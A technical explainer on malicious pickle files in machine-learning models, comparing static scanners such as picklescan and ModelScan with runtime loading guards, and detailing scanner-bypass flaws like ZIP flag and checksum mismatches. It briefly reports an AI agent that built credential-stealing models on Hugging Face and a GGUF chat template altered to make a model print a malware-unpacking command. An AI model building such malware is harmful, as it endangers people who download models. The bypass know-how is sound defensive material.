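# Runtime guards on machine-learning model loading, compared with static scanning of model files

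## What happens when a model file is loaded

A trained machine-learning model is mostly numbers, called weights, arranged in multi-dimensional arrays called tensors. People save trained models to files and share them, very often through Hugging Face, a website that hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). When someone downloads and loads a file, a program reads the bytes and rebuilds the model in memory. Most of this software runs in the programming language Python, which has a built-in format for saving objects, called pickle. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects. Some of those instructions import and call Python functions, so whoever wrote the file can run code on the computer of anyone who loads it.

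Two kinds of tool are meant to prevent that. A static scanner inspects a model file without loading it and reports anything that looks dangerous. A runtime guard is code inside the loading program that checks a model as it loads and can stop the load. Both are easier to judge once you know how the loading program processes the file, instruction by instruction.

### The pickle machine

The unpickler executes a pickle's instructions. It works as a very small computer with two areas of memory, the stack and the memo. The stack is a pile of Python objects, and most instructions put something on top of it or take something off. The memo is a numbered store for objects that later instructions will need again. The unpickler has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches STOP, and then returns the object on top of the stack. The source code of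 `pickletools`, Python's module for examining pickles, contains the fullest account of how the unpickler works.

The same module contains a harmless class to practise on, `_Example`, whose instances hold a single attribute named `value`. When a current version of Python saves an instance with the value 42, it writes the instructions below. (The table leaves out the ones that only copy objects into the memo.)

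| Instruction | What the unpickler does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO, FRAME | Reads the format version and the length of the data | empty |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the text "pickletools" | "pickletools" |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the text "_Example" | "pickletools", "_Example" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both texts off, imports the object they name, pushes it | the class `_Example` |
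| EMPTY_TUPLE | Pushes an empty list of arguments | the class, |
| NEWOBJ | Takes both off, creates an instance of the class, pushes it | a blank instance |
| EMPTY_DICT | Pushes an empty dictionary | the instance, { } |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE, BININT1 | Pushes the text "value" and the number 42 | the instance, { }, "value", 42 |
| SETITEM | Puts the pair into the dictionary | the instance, {"value": 42} |
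| BUILD | Applies the dictionary to the instance | the instance, with `value` = 42 |
| STOP | Returns the top object and ends | empty |

STACK_GLOBAL imports a class or function by name. Python saves only the name of its module and its name within that module, not its code, so the loading computer must already have the module. NEWOBJ then calls the class's `__new__` method to create a blank instance (the unpickler usually skips `__init__`, the method that normally sets an object up). BUILD fills in the instance. If the class defines `__setstate__`, BUILD calls it with the saved state; otherwise, as here, it copies the dictionary's entries into the object's attributes.

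Older versions of the format build the same object differently. Their import instruction, GLOBAL, contains the two names instead of taking them from the stack. The oldest version of the `_Example` file uses GLOBAL to import `_reconstructor`, a helper function from Python's standard library, then `_Example` and Python's base class `object`. It packs the two classes and an empty value into a tuple of arguments. REDUCE then takes a callable and a tuple of arguments off the stack, calls the callable with those arguments, and pushes the result. A callable here is any Python function or class that a pickle can import by name and call. BUILD sets the 42 as before.

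Python's developers never remove a pickle instruction, because old pickles have to stay readable. A file written today may therefore use GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL or both, along with a few rarer instructions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the security-relevant instructions into those that import, those that invoke and those that alter an existing object. The rarer import instructions include INST, which imports a class and constructs an instance in one step, and the EXT family, which carries only a number. The unpickler looks up that number in a registry inside the running Python program, so the file need not name the target at that point.

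### From importing and calling to running any code

REDUCE is used to rebuild objects that cannot be restored by copying their attributes. The class of such an object may define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a callable and its arguments. Python writes both into the file, and the unpickler makes the call at load time. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a tensor class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from disk.

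The machine doesn't check whether the callable is related to the object or to machine learning, so someone who writes the instructions by hand can make REDUCE call any callable that can be imported. The documentation of Python's *pickle* module gives an example, a stream of a few dozen bytes that imports `os.system`, the function that passes a command to the operating system. The example's command prints a greeting, but any other command would run the same way.

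An attacker can run any Python code on the victim's computer, even though the file can only name functions that already exist there. Python's built-in functions include `exec`, which runs a piece of text as a program, so the file only has to supply the text. That text can contain loops and conditions, which the pickle machine itself lacks. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article by the security company Trail of Bits, describes using GLOBAL and REDUCE together in this way.

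Even an import without a call can run code. The first time a program imports a module, Python executes the module's top-level statements, and Trail of Bits concludes that GLOBAL is dangerous even without a REDUCE after it. An attacker can do less with an import than with `exec`, because the module must already be present and its author decided what the top-level statements do. These limits no longer apply if the download includes Python files that land in a folder from which the program imports.

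BUILD also carries some risk because it can call a `__setstate__` method and change attributes on objects that the file did not create, such as a module or class it has just imported. Qin and colleagues count such attribute changes as an attack in their own right.

### Where find_class sits

GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL and INST all look up names by calling the unpickler's find_class method. Given a module name and an object name, find_class imports the module if the program hasn't already and returns the object, which goes onto the stack. In the table above, this happens in the STACK_GLOBAL row, two steps before NEWOBJ can use the class.

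This makes `find_class` the natural place for a check. Python's documentation shows how to write an unpickler that overrides the method to accept only five harmless built-in types (`range`, `complex`, `set`, `frozenset` and `slice`) and raise an error for every other name. On the greeting example, that unpickler stops at the import of `os.system`, so REDUCE never executes.

A check in find_class must run before the ordinary method, which imports the module and so runs its top-level code. Because find_class receives only a module name and an object name, the check cannot be based on the arguments REDUCE will pass later, or on whether the file will call the object at all. Once the check allows a callable, the file can call it with any arguments the file contains.

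Up to version 2.2, Python itself had a check of this kind, which let REDUCE call only functions registered as safe. The developers removed it in version 2.3, and a comment in the Android copy of the source records "the abandonment of any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. They had done no security analysis good enough to support a promise of safety, and saw no use that would justify the expense of one. The current documentation tells readers to unpickle only data they trust.

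### The same machine under different loaders

Most people who load a model call a function from a machine-learning library rather than calling `pickle.load` themselves. Qin and colleagues divide such a load into stages: the library's loader finds the pickle or pickles in the file, the unpickler executes them, and the resulting objects make up the model.

PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, saves a model as an archive in which a pickle describes the objects and separate entries hold the raw numbers. Its loader, `torch.load`, opens the archive and passes the pickle to an unpickler. Since version 2.6, the default unpickler has been a restricted one (weights-only loading), but it still interprets pickle instructions. `joblib.load`, common among users of the scikit-learn library, runs an extended version of Python's unpickler that can also read large arrays. NumPy, the standard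 library for numerical arrays, uses pickle only for arrays of arbitrary Python objects, and `numpy.load` reads these only if the caller passes `allow_pickle=True`.

A file's name or outer wrapping is thus a poor guide to its contents. Model files with a dozen different extensions may contain pickles, sometimes inside ZIP or TAR archives. When Qin and colleagues examined 1,266 files whose extensions suggested pickle but for which Hugging Face offered no valid scan result, 685 did turn out to need it for loading and 580 did not. (They could not get at the remaining one.)

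### Who controls what

In Kellas and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the model file. The victim loads it with an ordinary library such as PyTorch, and both the loading program and the library are trustworthy. The attacker wants to run arbitrary Python code, either during the load or afterwards. To delay execution, the attacker replaces one of the model's methods with a reference to harmful code, which runs when the program uses the model.

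The threat model excludes attackers who train the weights to misbehave on certain inputs, tamper with the library, or build a file that merely crashes the loader. Checking pickle instructions does not protect against the first two attacks.

Security researchers have warned about hostile pickles since 2011. Others have since found them on Hugging Face, containing code that collects details of the victim's system, steals credentials or opens a reverse shell (a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the victim's computer). The victim may notice nothing. When Trail of Bits inserted an extra call into the pickle of a short list, loading the pickle ran the call and then returned the original list. Knowing the publisher is only partly reassuring, because an intruder can add instructions to a legitimate model file without changing its public source code.

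### Why pickle persists

One remedy is a file format that contains no instructions to execute. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores only weights. According to Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the reference page for its software library, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. A loader reads the header and copies numbers from the listed positions, without importing or calling anything named in the file.

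The drawback is that the file holds only tensors and their labels. The model's structure, meaning which layers it has and how they connect, must come from code that the loading program already has. This is not a problem for well-known types of model, but if a model's author saved a whole tree of custom Python objects, someone has to rewrite the loading code. Pickle can represent almost any Python object without that work. Kellas and colleagues attribute its continued use to this convenience, the habits of PyTorch users, and the difficulty of converting models between formats.

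At ten points over about two years, they also recorded the file formats in every Hugging Face repository (the folder in which a publisher keeps a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, the last point, about 44.9% of these repositories contained pickle files and 21% had their models only in pickle. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories. Over the period, monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion. The 2.1 billion figure probably overstates how often people load pickle files, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered a SafeTensors version, and a user of such a repository may never load the pickle file. Publishers often keep the pickle file after converting a model so that older programs can still use it.

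A newer count is much lower. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had passed 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle in 929 of them, or 9.3%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%. The earlier study included popular repositories of any age and relied on file extensions, which overcounts somewhat, while the later one covered only new repositories and verified the doubtful files. The likely explanation for the gap is that most people who publish a new model now choose another format, while many older pickle files remain in use.

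SafeTensors, the newer format, also has institutional backing. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the default for distributing models on the company's site, and reports work with the PyTorch team on using it within PyTorch. Still, the 929 new repositories held 9,544 pickle-based files. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM were among the publishers, and the most popular file was downloaded 7.2 million times a month. A program that must accept whatever models its users bring will still receive pickle files for some years.

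## Scanning a model file before it is loaded

A static scanner has to find out what a pickle would do without executing it. This is possible because the names a pickle imports normally appear in the file as text. The scanner reads the instructions in order, notes each module and object name, and compares them with a list of names that an attacker could use to run code.

Picklescan and ModelScan are two widely used free scanners. Matthieu Maitre wrote picklescan, which deals almost entirely with pickles. Its newest version in June 2026 was 1.0.4, released on 2 March, according to piwheels' release list, *picklescan*. The security company Protect AI publishes ModelScan, whose newest version in May 2026 was 0.8.8. Its developers write in the manual, *ModelScan*, that picklescan heavily inspired them.

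### How a scan works, step by step

The scanner first uses clues from the file's extension and opening bytes to work out its type. A `.pkl` extension usually means a bare pickle, `.pt` or `.bin` a PyTorch model, and `.npy` a NumPy array. Opening bytes help because some formats, such as ZIP, start with a fixed signature. If the file is an archive, the scanner opens it and looks for pickles among the entries. In a typical PyTorch archive, the pickle is called `data.pkl`.

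Next, the scanner reads the pickle's instructions. The `genops` function in Python's `pickletools` module lists each instruction with its argument, without executing any of them. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the company built its own scan of pickle imports on `genops`. The scanner picklescan also uses it.

The scanner collects the imports from this list. A GLOBAL instruction contains both names, so the scanner can read them directly. STACK_GLOBAL takes its names from the stack, which doesn't exist during a static scan, so the scanner has to work out which two strings would be on top at that point. In the `_Example` file from the previous section, they are the two strings pushed just before, "pickletools" and "_Example". In other files one or both may come from the memo, so the scanner also has to keep track of what earlier instructions stored there.

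The scanner then looks up each name. picklescan rates certain imports as dangerous, including `eval`, a built-in function that evaluates text as Python code. An import that isn't on the list of dangerous names may get the milder rating "suspicious". Because the scanner has the whole file, it can also detect whether a later REDUCE instruction will call the imported function, which a check in find_class can't do.

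A scan ends with a report. *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, picklescan's page on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, suggests first trying the scanner on `totally-harmless-model`, a booby-trapped demonstration model at Hugging Face. The output gives the location of the pickle inside the archive and the import found there, `eval`, followed by a summary listing one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous import. picklescan also returns an exit code, a number that other programs can act on. The code is 0 if picklescan found no malware, 1 if it found some, and 2 if the scan failed.

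ModelScan works in much the same way. Protect AI describes it as reading the file's bytes in order, as text, and looking for signatures of unsafe code. It rates what it finds as critical, high, medium or low. Besides ordinary pickles and the variants that joblib and similar libraries write, it covers two formats from the TensorFlow and Keras libraries, H5 and SavedModel. Unsafe content looks different in these formats. In Protect AI's example, a model contains operations called ReadFile and WriteFile, which an attacker could use to read the victim's cloud credentials and copy them somewhere else. ModelScan has the same three exit codes as picklescan, and also returns 3 if it received no file of a supported type and 4 if the user called it incorrectly.

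### What Hugging Face does with uploads

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the owner saves a new version to the site. The result can take a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, and then appears as a badge beside the file. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have ended in an error. For pickle files, the site also lists the imports and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, does not audit Python packages, and leaves the final judgement to the user.

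Hugging Face has added scanners over the years. At first the import scan ran alongside only ClamAV, a free antivirus program that did not recognise pickle attacks. In August 2025 Cisco, which develops ClamAV, announced that the program could now detect malicious code in `.pt` and `.pkl` files and would scan every public file on the site. Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, also checks the public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on that company. JFrog, another security company, built its model scanner to reduce false positives (harmless models that a scanner flags), because code inside model weights is not always malicious, according to the Hugging Face page on JFrog. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, announced that its results would appear on the site.

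When a scan flags a file, Hugging Face leaves it in place, displays a warning to people who visit the repository, and advises the owner to remove it. Once the file is removed, the repository counts as safe again. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning for a pickle as "a little tag" next to the file. A script that downloads a model by name doesn't open the web page, so the person running it may never learn of the warning.

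Hugging Face takes down some repositories. On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported that an AI agent had published models designed to steal login credentials, and Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). One of the models contained no weights and had drawn no warning.

The absence of a warning is weak evidence that a file is safe. In 2025, Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository, and the hosting site's scanners did not detect it. Early that year, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but weren't marked "unsafe". Anyone protecting a program therefore has good reason to run a scanner as well as check the site's badges.

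### What scanning early makes possible

A file can be scanned before anyone shares it. One scan at Hugging Face can warn every later visitor. A company that keeps approved models in its own store can reject a bad one before it reaches any employee's computer. picklescan can check a file directly from a web address or a Hugging Face repository, which makes scanning easy to automate.

Protect AI recommends scanning a model when it arrives from outside, after any further training, and again just before it is deployed, in case someone has tampered with the stored copy.

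Since the scanner executes nothing from the file, it can examine a hostile model on a machine with no machine-learning software and nothing worth stealing. picklescan needs no other packages, except NumPy to scan `.npy` files. A runtime guard, by contrast, runs inside the program the attacker is trying to reach, which may have access to passwords or customer data.

Scanning also requires no changes to the loading program. This is an advantage if the program's supplier won't let customers change it, or if a dozen teams in a company have each written their own loading code. The teams can all use the same scan, whatever functions they call to load the file.

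A scanner can also check formats other than pickle. In November 2026, a researcher who publishes under the name Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the main campaign, which used GGUF, a common format for language models that people run on their own computers. The attacker hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of the files, and later altered the template that formats chat prompts so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. A guard that checks pickle imports would have had nothing to examine in these files.

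Five models out of more than three million is a very small share, though the count includes only what Düzgün's scan could recognise. The case also supports repeated scanning. The attacker uploaded the hidden program first and later added the malicious template that activates it, so a scan of the first version for malicious templates would have found none.

### Dangerous names missing from the list

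A scanner can read a pickle's instructions and catch the import of `eval` or a few similar functions, but these aren't the only ways to run code. Python's standard library and its many add-on packages contain other functions that call `eval` internally or start another program, and a pickle can import those instead. Luc Georges overlooked these functions when he argued in Hugging Face's 2022 documentation on pickle scanning that an attack always leaves a trace, the import of `eval`. A denylist catches such a function only after someone has added its name.

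picklescan's history contains several examples. Early in 2025 its list did not include the function that starts pip, Python's package installer. A pickle could therefore have pip fetch and install a malicious package, as Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* explains. (Sonatype is a company that works on the security of software supply chains.) By version 0.0.23, in March 2025, picklescan's maintainer had closed this gap.

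Another gap arose because picklescan matched only exact module names. It rated the standard-library package `asyncio` as dangerous because the package can start other programs, but it rated a pickle that named a module inside the package as only "suspicious". JFrog reported this flaw, and version 0.0.31 fixed it.

Version 0.0.33, released in December 2025, dealt with a subtler case. The list was missing two functions, one that finds an object from its name and one that calls a method on whatever object it receives. According to GitLab, which maintains a public database of security advisories, a pickle could use them together to reach a dangerous function without importing it directly. Such gaps are hard to anticipate because neither function does anything alarming by itself.

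The list was still incomplete in 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (3 March 2026) records that picklescan 1.0.3 did not block at least seven standard-library modules that can run commands or evaluate code. The scanner reported zero issues for a malicious file that used them. Version 1.0.4 was released the day before the advisory, which suggests it contains the fix.

picklescan had twenty releases between 26 February 2025 and 2 March 2026, so a copy that nobody updates soon falls behind. JFrog admits that a denylist can't detect kinds of attack that nobody has catalogued. It still prefers a well-maintained denylist to a strict allowlist, which in its view slows developers down and tempts them to switch the protection off. (JFrog sells a scanning service with a research team behind it, so it has an interest in this answer.)

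*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that leading scanners missed malicious models because they did not recognise many risky functions and did not cover many of the ways machine-learning libraries load pickles.

### When the scanner and the loader disagree

Even with a complete list of dangerous names, a scanner has to find the same instructions in the file that the loader will execute. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) therefore treats it as crucial that picklescan interpret files exactly as PyTorch would. The two programs use different code to open a file, and where their behavior differs, an attacker may be able to build a file that PyTorch loads but picklescan can't read.

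Researchers have reported a series of such flaws in picklescan. Most have a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known security flaw.

One of them, CVE-2025-1945, concerns ZIP archives. Each entry in an archive has a header with flags that describe how to read it, such as whether it is encrypted. picklescan opened archives with Python's `zipfile` module, which raises an error on certain flags that PyTorch's `torch.load` ignores. An attacker could change a flag on one entry to stop picklescan from scanning the archive, and PyTorch would still load the model and the malicious pickle in it. According to Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1945*, picklescan 0.0.23 fixed the flaw.

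By that version, picklescan's maintainer had also fixed two related flaws that Sonatype found. In the first, a mismatch between an entry's filename in its own header and in the archive's directory again caused an error in `zipfile` but not in PyTorch (CVE-2025-1944). In the second, picklescan selected entries to read by file extension, so it skipped a pickle with an unusual extension (CVE-2025-1889).

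Sonatype had recommended a more relaxed ZIP reader that continues past unexpected flags. By version 0.0.29, picklescan had a file called `relaxed_zipfile.py`, but its reader was still stricter than PyTorch's. A ZIP archive stores a checksum for each entry, a number calculated from the contents, so that a reader can detect damage. Python's ZIP module raises an error if the checksum is wrong, but PyTorch's developers build their ZIP reader with this check switched off.

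A wrong checksum in an archive made picklescan stop before it had analysed the contents, but PyTorch loaded the same archive without an error. NIST's record of this picklescan flaw, *CVE-2025-10156 Detail*, links to a line in `relaxed_zipfile.py`. Picklescan 0.0.31 fixed the flaw in September 2025, a little over two months after JFrog reported it.

The same release fixed CVE-2025-10155, which an attacker could exploit by renaming a file. picklescan used the file's extension to decide how to read it, whereas PyTorch uses the contents. If a bare pickle had the extension `.bin`, picklescan tried to read it as a PyTorch model, failed, and returned an error. It did not then try an ordinary pickle scan, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) explains. But `torch.load` recognised the file as a pickle and executed it. The fix is to check the contents for known archive types and, if none matches, to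 read the file as a plain pickle whatever its name. Corgea's *Picklescan Bypass is Possible via File Extension Mismatch* shows this change in code.

A similar mismatch between PyTorch and picklescan became public in February 2026. It involved the header of PyTorch's older, non-ZIP file format, which `torch.load` still accepts. A file in this format begins with a "magic number", a fixed value that identifies the format and is stored as a small pickle. PyTorch unpickles it and checks the result, but picklescan looked for the number written out among the pickle's instructions. If a function call in the pickle produced the number instead, PyTorch got the value it expected and picklescan found nothing. According to GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026), every version of picklescan before 1.0.3 has this flaw.

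The demonstrations of the ZIP-flag and magic-number flaws both load the file with PyTorch's weights-only loading switched off. This mode is now on by default, so a program using the default would have had a further check after the scan failed. The people most at risk had switched the mode off, perhaps to load an older model, and relied on the scanner instead.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matter most. JFrog scored the file-extension flaw 9.3 out of 10, while GitLab's database gives it 7.8. Sonatype scored the ZIP-flag flaw only 5.3, although the outcome is much the same, because the scanner fails and the malicious model loads.

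### Failed scans

In each of the flaws involving flags, checksums, file extensions and magic numbers, picklescan ended with an error and never examined the malicious pickle. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2873* (2026) reproduces the output for the magic-number flaw: a message about an invalid number, then a summary with zero files scanned, zero infected and zero dangerous imports. Someone who checks only the count of infected files, whether by eye or with a script, will take this for a clean result.

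JFrog advises removing a model immediately if its scan fails for any reason. An automated check should accept a model only if the scanner returns exit code 0 and the report lists the file as scanned. For ModelScan, exit code 3 should also count as a failure, because it means the tool scanned no files. ModelScan can also list the files it skipped in a folder, which is worth checking for the same reason. This policy will reject some harmless files that are damaged or unusual, and someone will have to review those by hand.

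A scanner can misread a file without raising an error. For example, picklescan skipped the pickles with unusual extensions in CVE-2025-1889. A bug in how picklescan parsed instructions, which became public in August 2025, also let malicious pickles through. According to GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), the bypass also worked against ModelScan and Hugging Face's online pickle scanners.

Cisco's researchers looked for such faults with a fuzzer, a program that generates many unusual inputs to find ones that cause trouble. Random changes to a pickle mostly produce files that a scanner rejects at once, so the fuzzer keeps its own copy of the stack and memo as it writes and picks only instructions that are valid at that point. The resulting pickles are unusual but follow the format's rules, so they reach code deep in the scanner.

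Some of them crashed Cisco's own scanner or made it stop before finishing. The researchers then found similar problems in picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling, a pickle analyser from Trail of Bits. Cisco lists fixed versions of picklescan (0.0.32) and Fickling (0.1.5), but none of ModelScan.

Sonatype recommends using several scanners together. That helps less if they make the same mistakes, as picklescan and ModelScan have done more than once. Cisco's test on Hugging Face suggests how a different scanner can help. Cisco uploaded two of the troublesome pickles, and some of the site's scanners left them marked "Queued" indefinitely, but ClamAV, which Cisco develops, flagged both as suspicious.

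## Placing the check inside the loading process

A static scanner protects a program only if someone runs it on every file and it reads each file the same way the loader will. A runtime guard runs whenever the program loads a model, and some guards check the same instructions the unpickler executes.

The code that loads a model is usually inside PyTorch or a library built on it, and the next update would overwrite any edits made there. Guards therefore rely on monkey-patching, which means replacing a function or class in a running program with another of the same name.

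### Monkey-patching

A Python module is an object, and any code in the program can replace its functions. The lines below use this to run a check before `pickle.load`.

```python
import pickle

ordinary_load = pickle.load           # keep the original

def guarded_load(file, **options):
    start = file.tell()               # note the position in the file
    if not looks_safe(file):          # any static analysis
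        raise pickle.UnpicklingError("model refused")
    file.seek(start)                  # go back to where the pickle begins
    return ordinary_load(file, **options)

pickle.load = guarded_load            # the replacement
```

After the last line, code that calls `pickle.load` runs `guarded_load` instead, without changes to the calling code. This is the simplest form of a scan-then-load hook. If the analysis rejects the file, `guarded_load` raises an error and the ordinary loader never starts.

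The replacement affects only code that looks up the name afterwards. A library that has already executed `from pickle import load` will keep using the original function because it has its own reference to it. Similarly, a subclass of `pickle.Unpickler` that a library has already defined keeps its original parent.

Guards have to start early because a library may copy a reference to pickle's loading function when it is imported, and activating the guard after that can be too late. PyPI's *Fickling*, the page for version 0.1.13 of Trail of Bits' pickle analyser, tells users to activate protection before importing torch, numpy or any other library that uses pickle. The instructions for an earlier version, preserved in CERN's *fickling 0.1.11*, asked only that users activate it before loading a model.

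### Four places to intervene

A guard can intercept a load at the loader function, the `Unpickler` class, or that class's `find_class` method, or through an event that Python raises for every import a pickle requests.

| Place | What the guard receives | When it acts | How other code can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader function, such as `pickle.load` or `torch.load` | The path or open file, and the caller's options | Before the unpickler starts | By assigning the original function to the name |
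| `Unpickler` class | The stream of bytes that holds the pickle | When a library creates an unpickler or starts it | By assigning the original class to the name |
| find_class method | A module name and an object name | At each import, before Python imports the module | By assigning the original class to the name |
| Audit event `pickle.find_class` | The same two names | At each import, as the standard find_class begins | It can't, while the interpreter is running |

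**The loader function** gives a guard the most context. A guard around `torch.load` has the whole archive, so it can run a full scan. It also receives the caller's options, so it can, for example, refuse any call that switches weights-only loading off. But it covers only the function it replaces, and libraries don't all load pickles through the same function. In November 2025 a Fickling developer committed a change titled "Fix PyTorch v1.3+ hook bypass by hooking pickle.Unpickler class", according to Vibe Security Radar, a site that traces security flaws to the code changes behind them. Fickling had been replacing `pickle.load`, which PyTorch doesn't call for files in its newer format. PyTorch instead builds its own unpickler from the `Unpickler` class.

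A guard can catch such libraries by replacing the `Unpickler` class. By this stage the library has opened the archive and found the pickle, so the guard doesn't need its own ZIP reader and can't repeat picklescan's mistakes with flags and checksums. The guard also has to replace the standard `pickle.load`, which is written in C and creates its unpickler internally, without looking up the name `pickle.Unpickler`. *GHSA-WCCX-J62J-R448* (2026), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that Fickling's `run_hook()` function puts Fickling's loader in place of `pickle.load` and replaces the `Unpickler` class in both `pickle` and `_pickle`, the C module underneath. Up to version 0.1.8, `run_hook()` left three other loading functions unpatched.

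The unpickler calls its `find_class` method for each import, so an enforcing hook should check imports there. Python doesn't let a program overwrite a method of the built-in `Unpickler` class, so the guard defines a subclass and installs that instead.

```python
class GuardedUnpickler(pickle.Unpickler):
    def find_class(self, module, name):
        if (module, name) not in PERMITTED:
            raise pickle.UnpicklingError(f"{module}.{name} refused")
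        return super().find_class(module, name)
```

The real unpickler passes this guard the two names, so the guard doesn't have to reconstruct the stack as a static scanner does. An attacker gains nothing by building a pickle that confuses such a reconstruction. However, the guard receives the names as they are written in the file. For older pickle versions, the standard method then translates Python 2 module names into their current equivalents, so a check that runs before this translation has to allow for both spellings.

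An enforcing hook acts in the middle of a load, so a pickle may have already imported and called several permitted callables by the time the hook blocks a forbidden one.

find_class never receives the arguments of a call, but a guard can inspect them by using the slower, pure-Python version of the unpickler, which has a separate method for each instruction. A guard that overrides the method for REDUCE receives both the callable and its arguments, and can distinguish a function the file calls from one it only stores. These methods are internal to Python, so a new release may change them.

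Python's audit hooks can check model loading without replacing any existing code. Since version 3.8, a program has been able to register a hook, which is a function that the interpreter calls on certain sensitive operations, such as opening a file or compiling code. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that introduced the feature, lists `pickle.find_class` among the events that trigger a hook. If the hook raises an exception, the operation stops.

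```python
import sys

def check_pickle_import(event, args):
    if event == "pickle.find_class" and args not in PERMITTED:
        raise RuntimeError(f"pickle import refused: {args}")

sys.addaudithook(check_pickle_import)
```

Python's own test of this event, in remotebranch.eu's *audit tests*, uses two pickles. The first imports and calls the harmless function `str`. It loads normally until the test adds a hook that rejects the event, after which loading fails with an error. The second contains only a few letters and numbers, and the hook doesn't affect it because it imports nothing.

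An audit hook covers any load that reaches the standard find_class method, regardless of which loading functions a library calls or whether it copied them before the hook was installed. PyTorch's weights-only mode is an exception because it looks up names with its own code and doesn't raise the audit event. Hooks added from Python cover only the current interpreter, while those added from C cover every interpreter in the process.

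The hook also runs when Python programs use pickle for other purposes, such as passing data between processes. Because the event doesn't identify the file being loaded, a list written for models would block some of that traffic too. A program can't remove the hook for one trusted file, because Python provides no way to remove or replace it. The hook would have to check a variable to decide whether to enforce the list, and other code could change that variable. In the proposal, Dower writes that Python should generally shut down after a hook raises an exception, rather than catch it and continue. That doesn't suit a server that needs to refuse one model and load the next.

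Dower explains why a hook that ignores the names and instead refuses harmful actions is unlikely to work as a general defence, even though there are also events for running code, opening files and connecting to the network. Every past attempt to confine untrusted code inside Python's standard interpreter has failed, because the operations that need restricting are ones Python itself depends on. For instance, importing a module from source requires compiling code, and loading a legitimate model often imports modules.

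Other code can undo a monkey-patch, but an attacker must usually be running code in the process already to do so, and a malicious model that has got that far has no need to remove the guard. A hook that nobody can remove is more useful against accidents, such as a forgotten debugging line or a second library that patches the same function. It may also keep logging after an intrusion, which Dower considers more important than early prevention.

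### Installing a guard

The simplest method is to call the guard explicitly at the top of the program, which takes one import and one function call with Fickling. Anyone who reads the program can see the guard, but someone has to add these lines above the other imports in every program that loads models.

A context manager, a Python object that runs code when the program enters and leaves a `with` block, can limit the guard to that block. It installs the patch on entry and removes it on exit. Fickling's `check_safety()` can work this way, and its guard then does not check files that the program loads after the block. If the exit step always restored Python's ordinary loader, it would also remove any guard that was active before the block. According to PyPI, Fickling's context manager restores whatever function was in place on entry.

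This arrangement can still fail in multithreaded programs, because all threads share the name `pickle.load` and a context manager that patches it can't give each thread its own setting. If one thread enters a block and installs the guard, and a second thread then enters its own block, the first thread restores the ordinary loader when it leaves. The second thread is still inside its block and may be about to load a file. A guard that stays on from the start is safer in such a program.

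The small project ml-modelguard provides a context manager, `patched()`, that guards the ordinary loading functions of PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn and the ONNX model format within its block, according to PyPI's *ModelGuard*. It also has a separate `safe_load()` function for each framework. The project uses a restricted unpickler for pickles and can require a digital signature from a trusted publisher. It is at an early stage (version 0.2.1), and the test results on its page come from its own developers.

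An import hook is useful when the guard has to patch a large library that the program may never use. Without the hook, the installer would have to import PyTorch before replacing `torch.load`, which can slow down every start of the program. Python keeps a list of finders, objects that locate modules, and the installer puts its own finder at the front. When the program imports torch, this finder uses the others to locate the real library and lets Python execute the library's code. It then replaces `torch.load` before the import statement finishes, so even a program that uses `from torch import load` gets the guarded function.

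The patch doesn't reach parts of PyTorch that copied the original function during the import. It also isn't applied if the program imported PyTorch before the guard installed its finder, because Python reuses the loaded module without calling the finder. The installer should therefore check for libraries that are already loaded and patch them immediately. Fickling has had an import hook since version 0.1.0, according to release notes in the database of Safety CLI, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages. The notes also list a global function hook and a context manager.

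An administrator can use either of two kinds of startup file to install a guard in every program that uses a given Python installation, without changing the programs themselves. When Python starts, it normally imports a module called `sitecustomize` if one exists. It also executes any line that begins with `import` in the `.pth` files in its add-on package folder. Virtual environments have their own package folders, so each needs its own copy of the startup file.

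This method can fail without stopping the program. If the startup code raises an error, Python prints a message and normally continues, so the program runs unguarded. Python also skips both kinds of file when started with the `-S` option. A program that depends on a guard should therefore test it at startup by trying to load a harmless pickle that the guard ought to refuse, and exit if the load succeeds.

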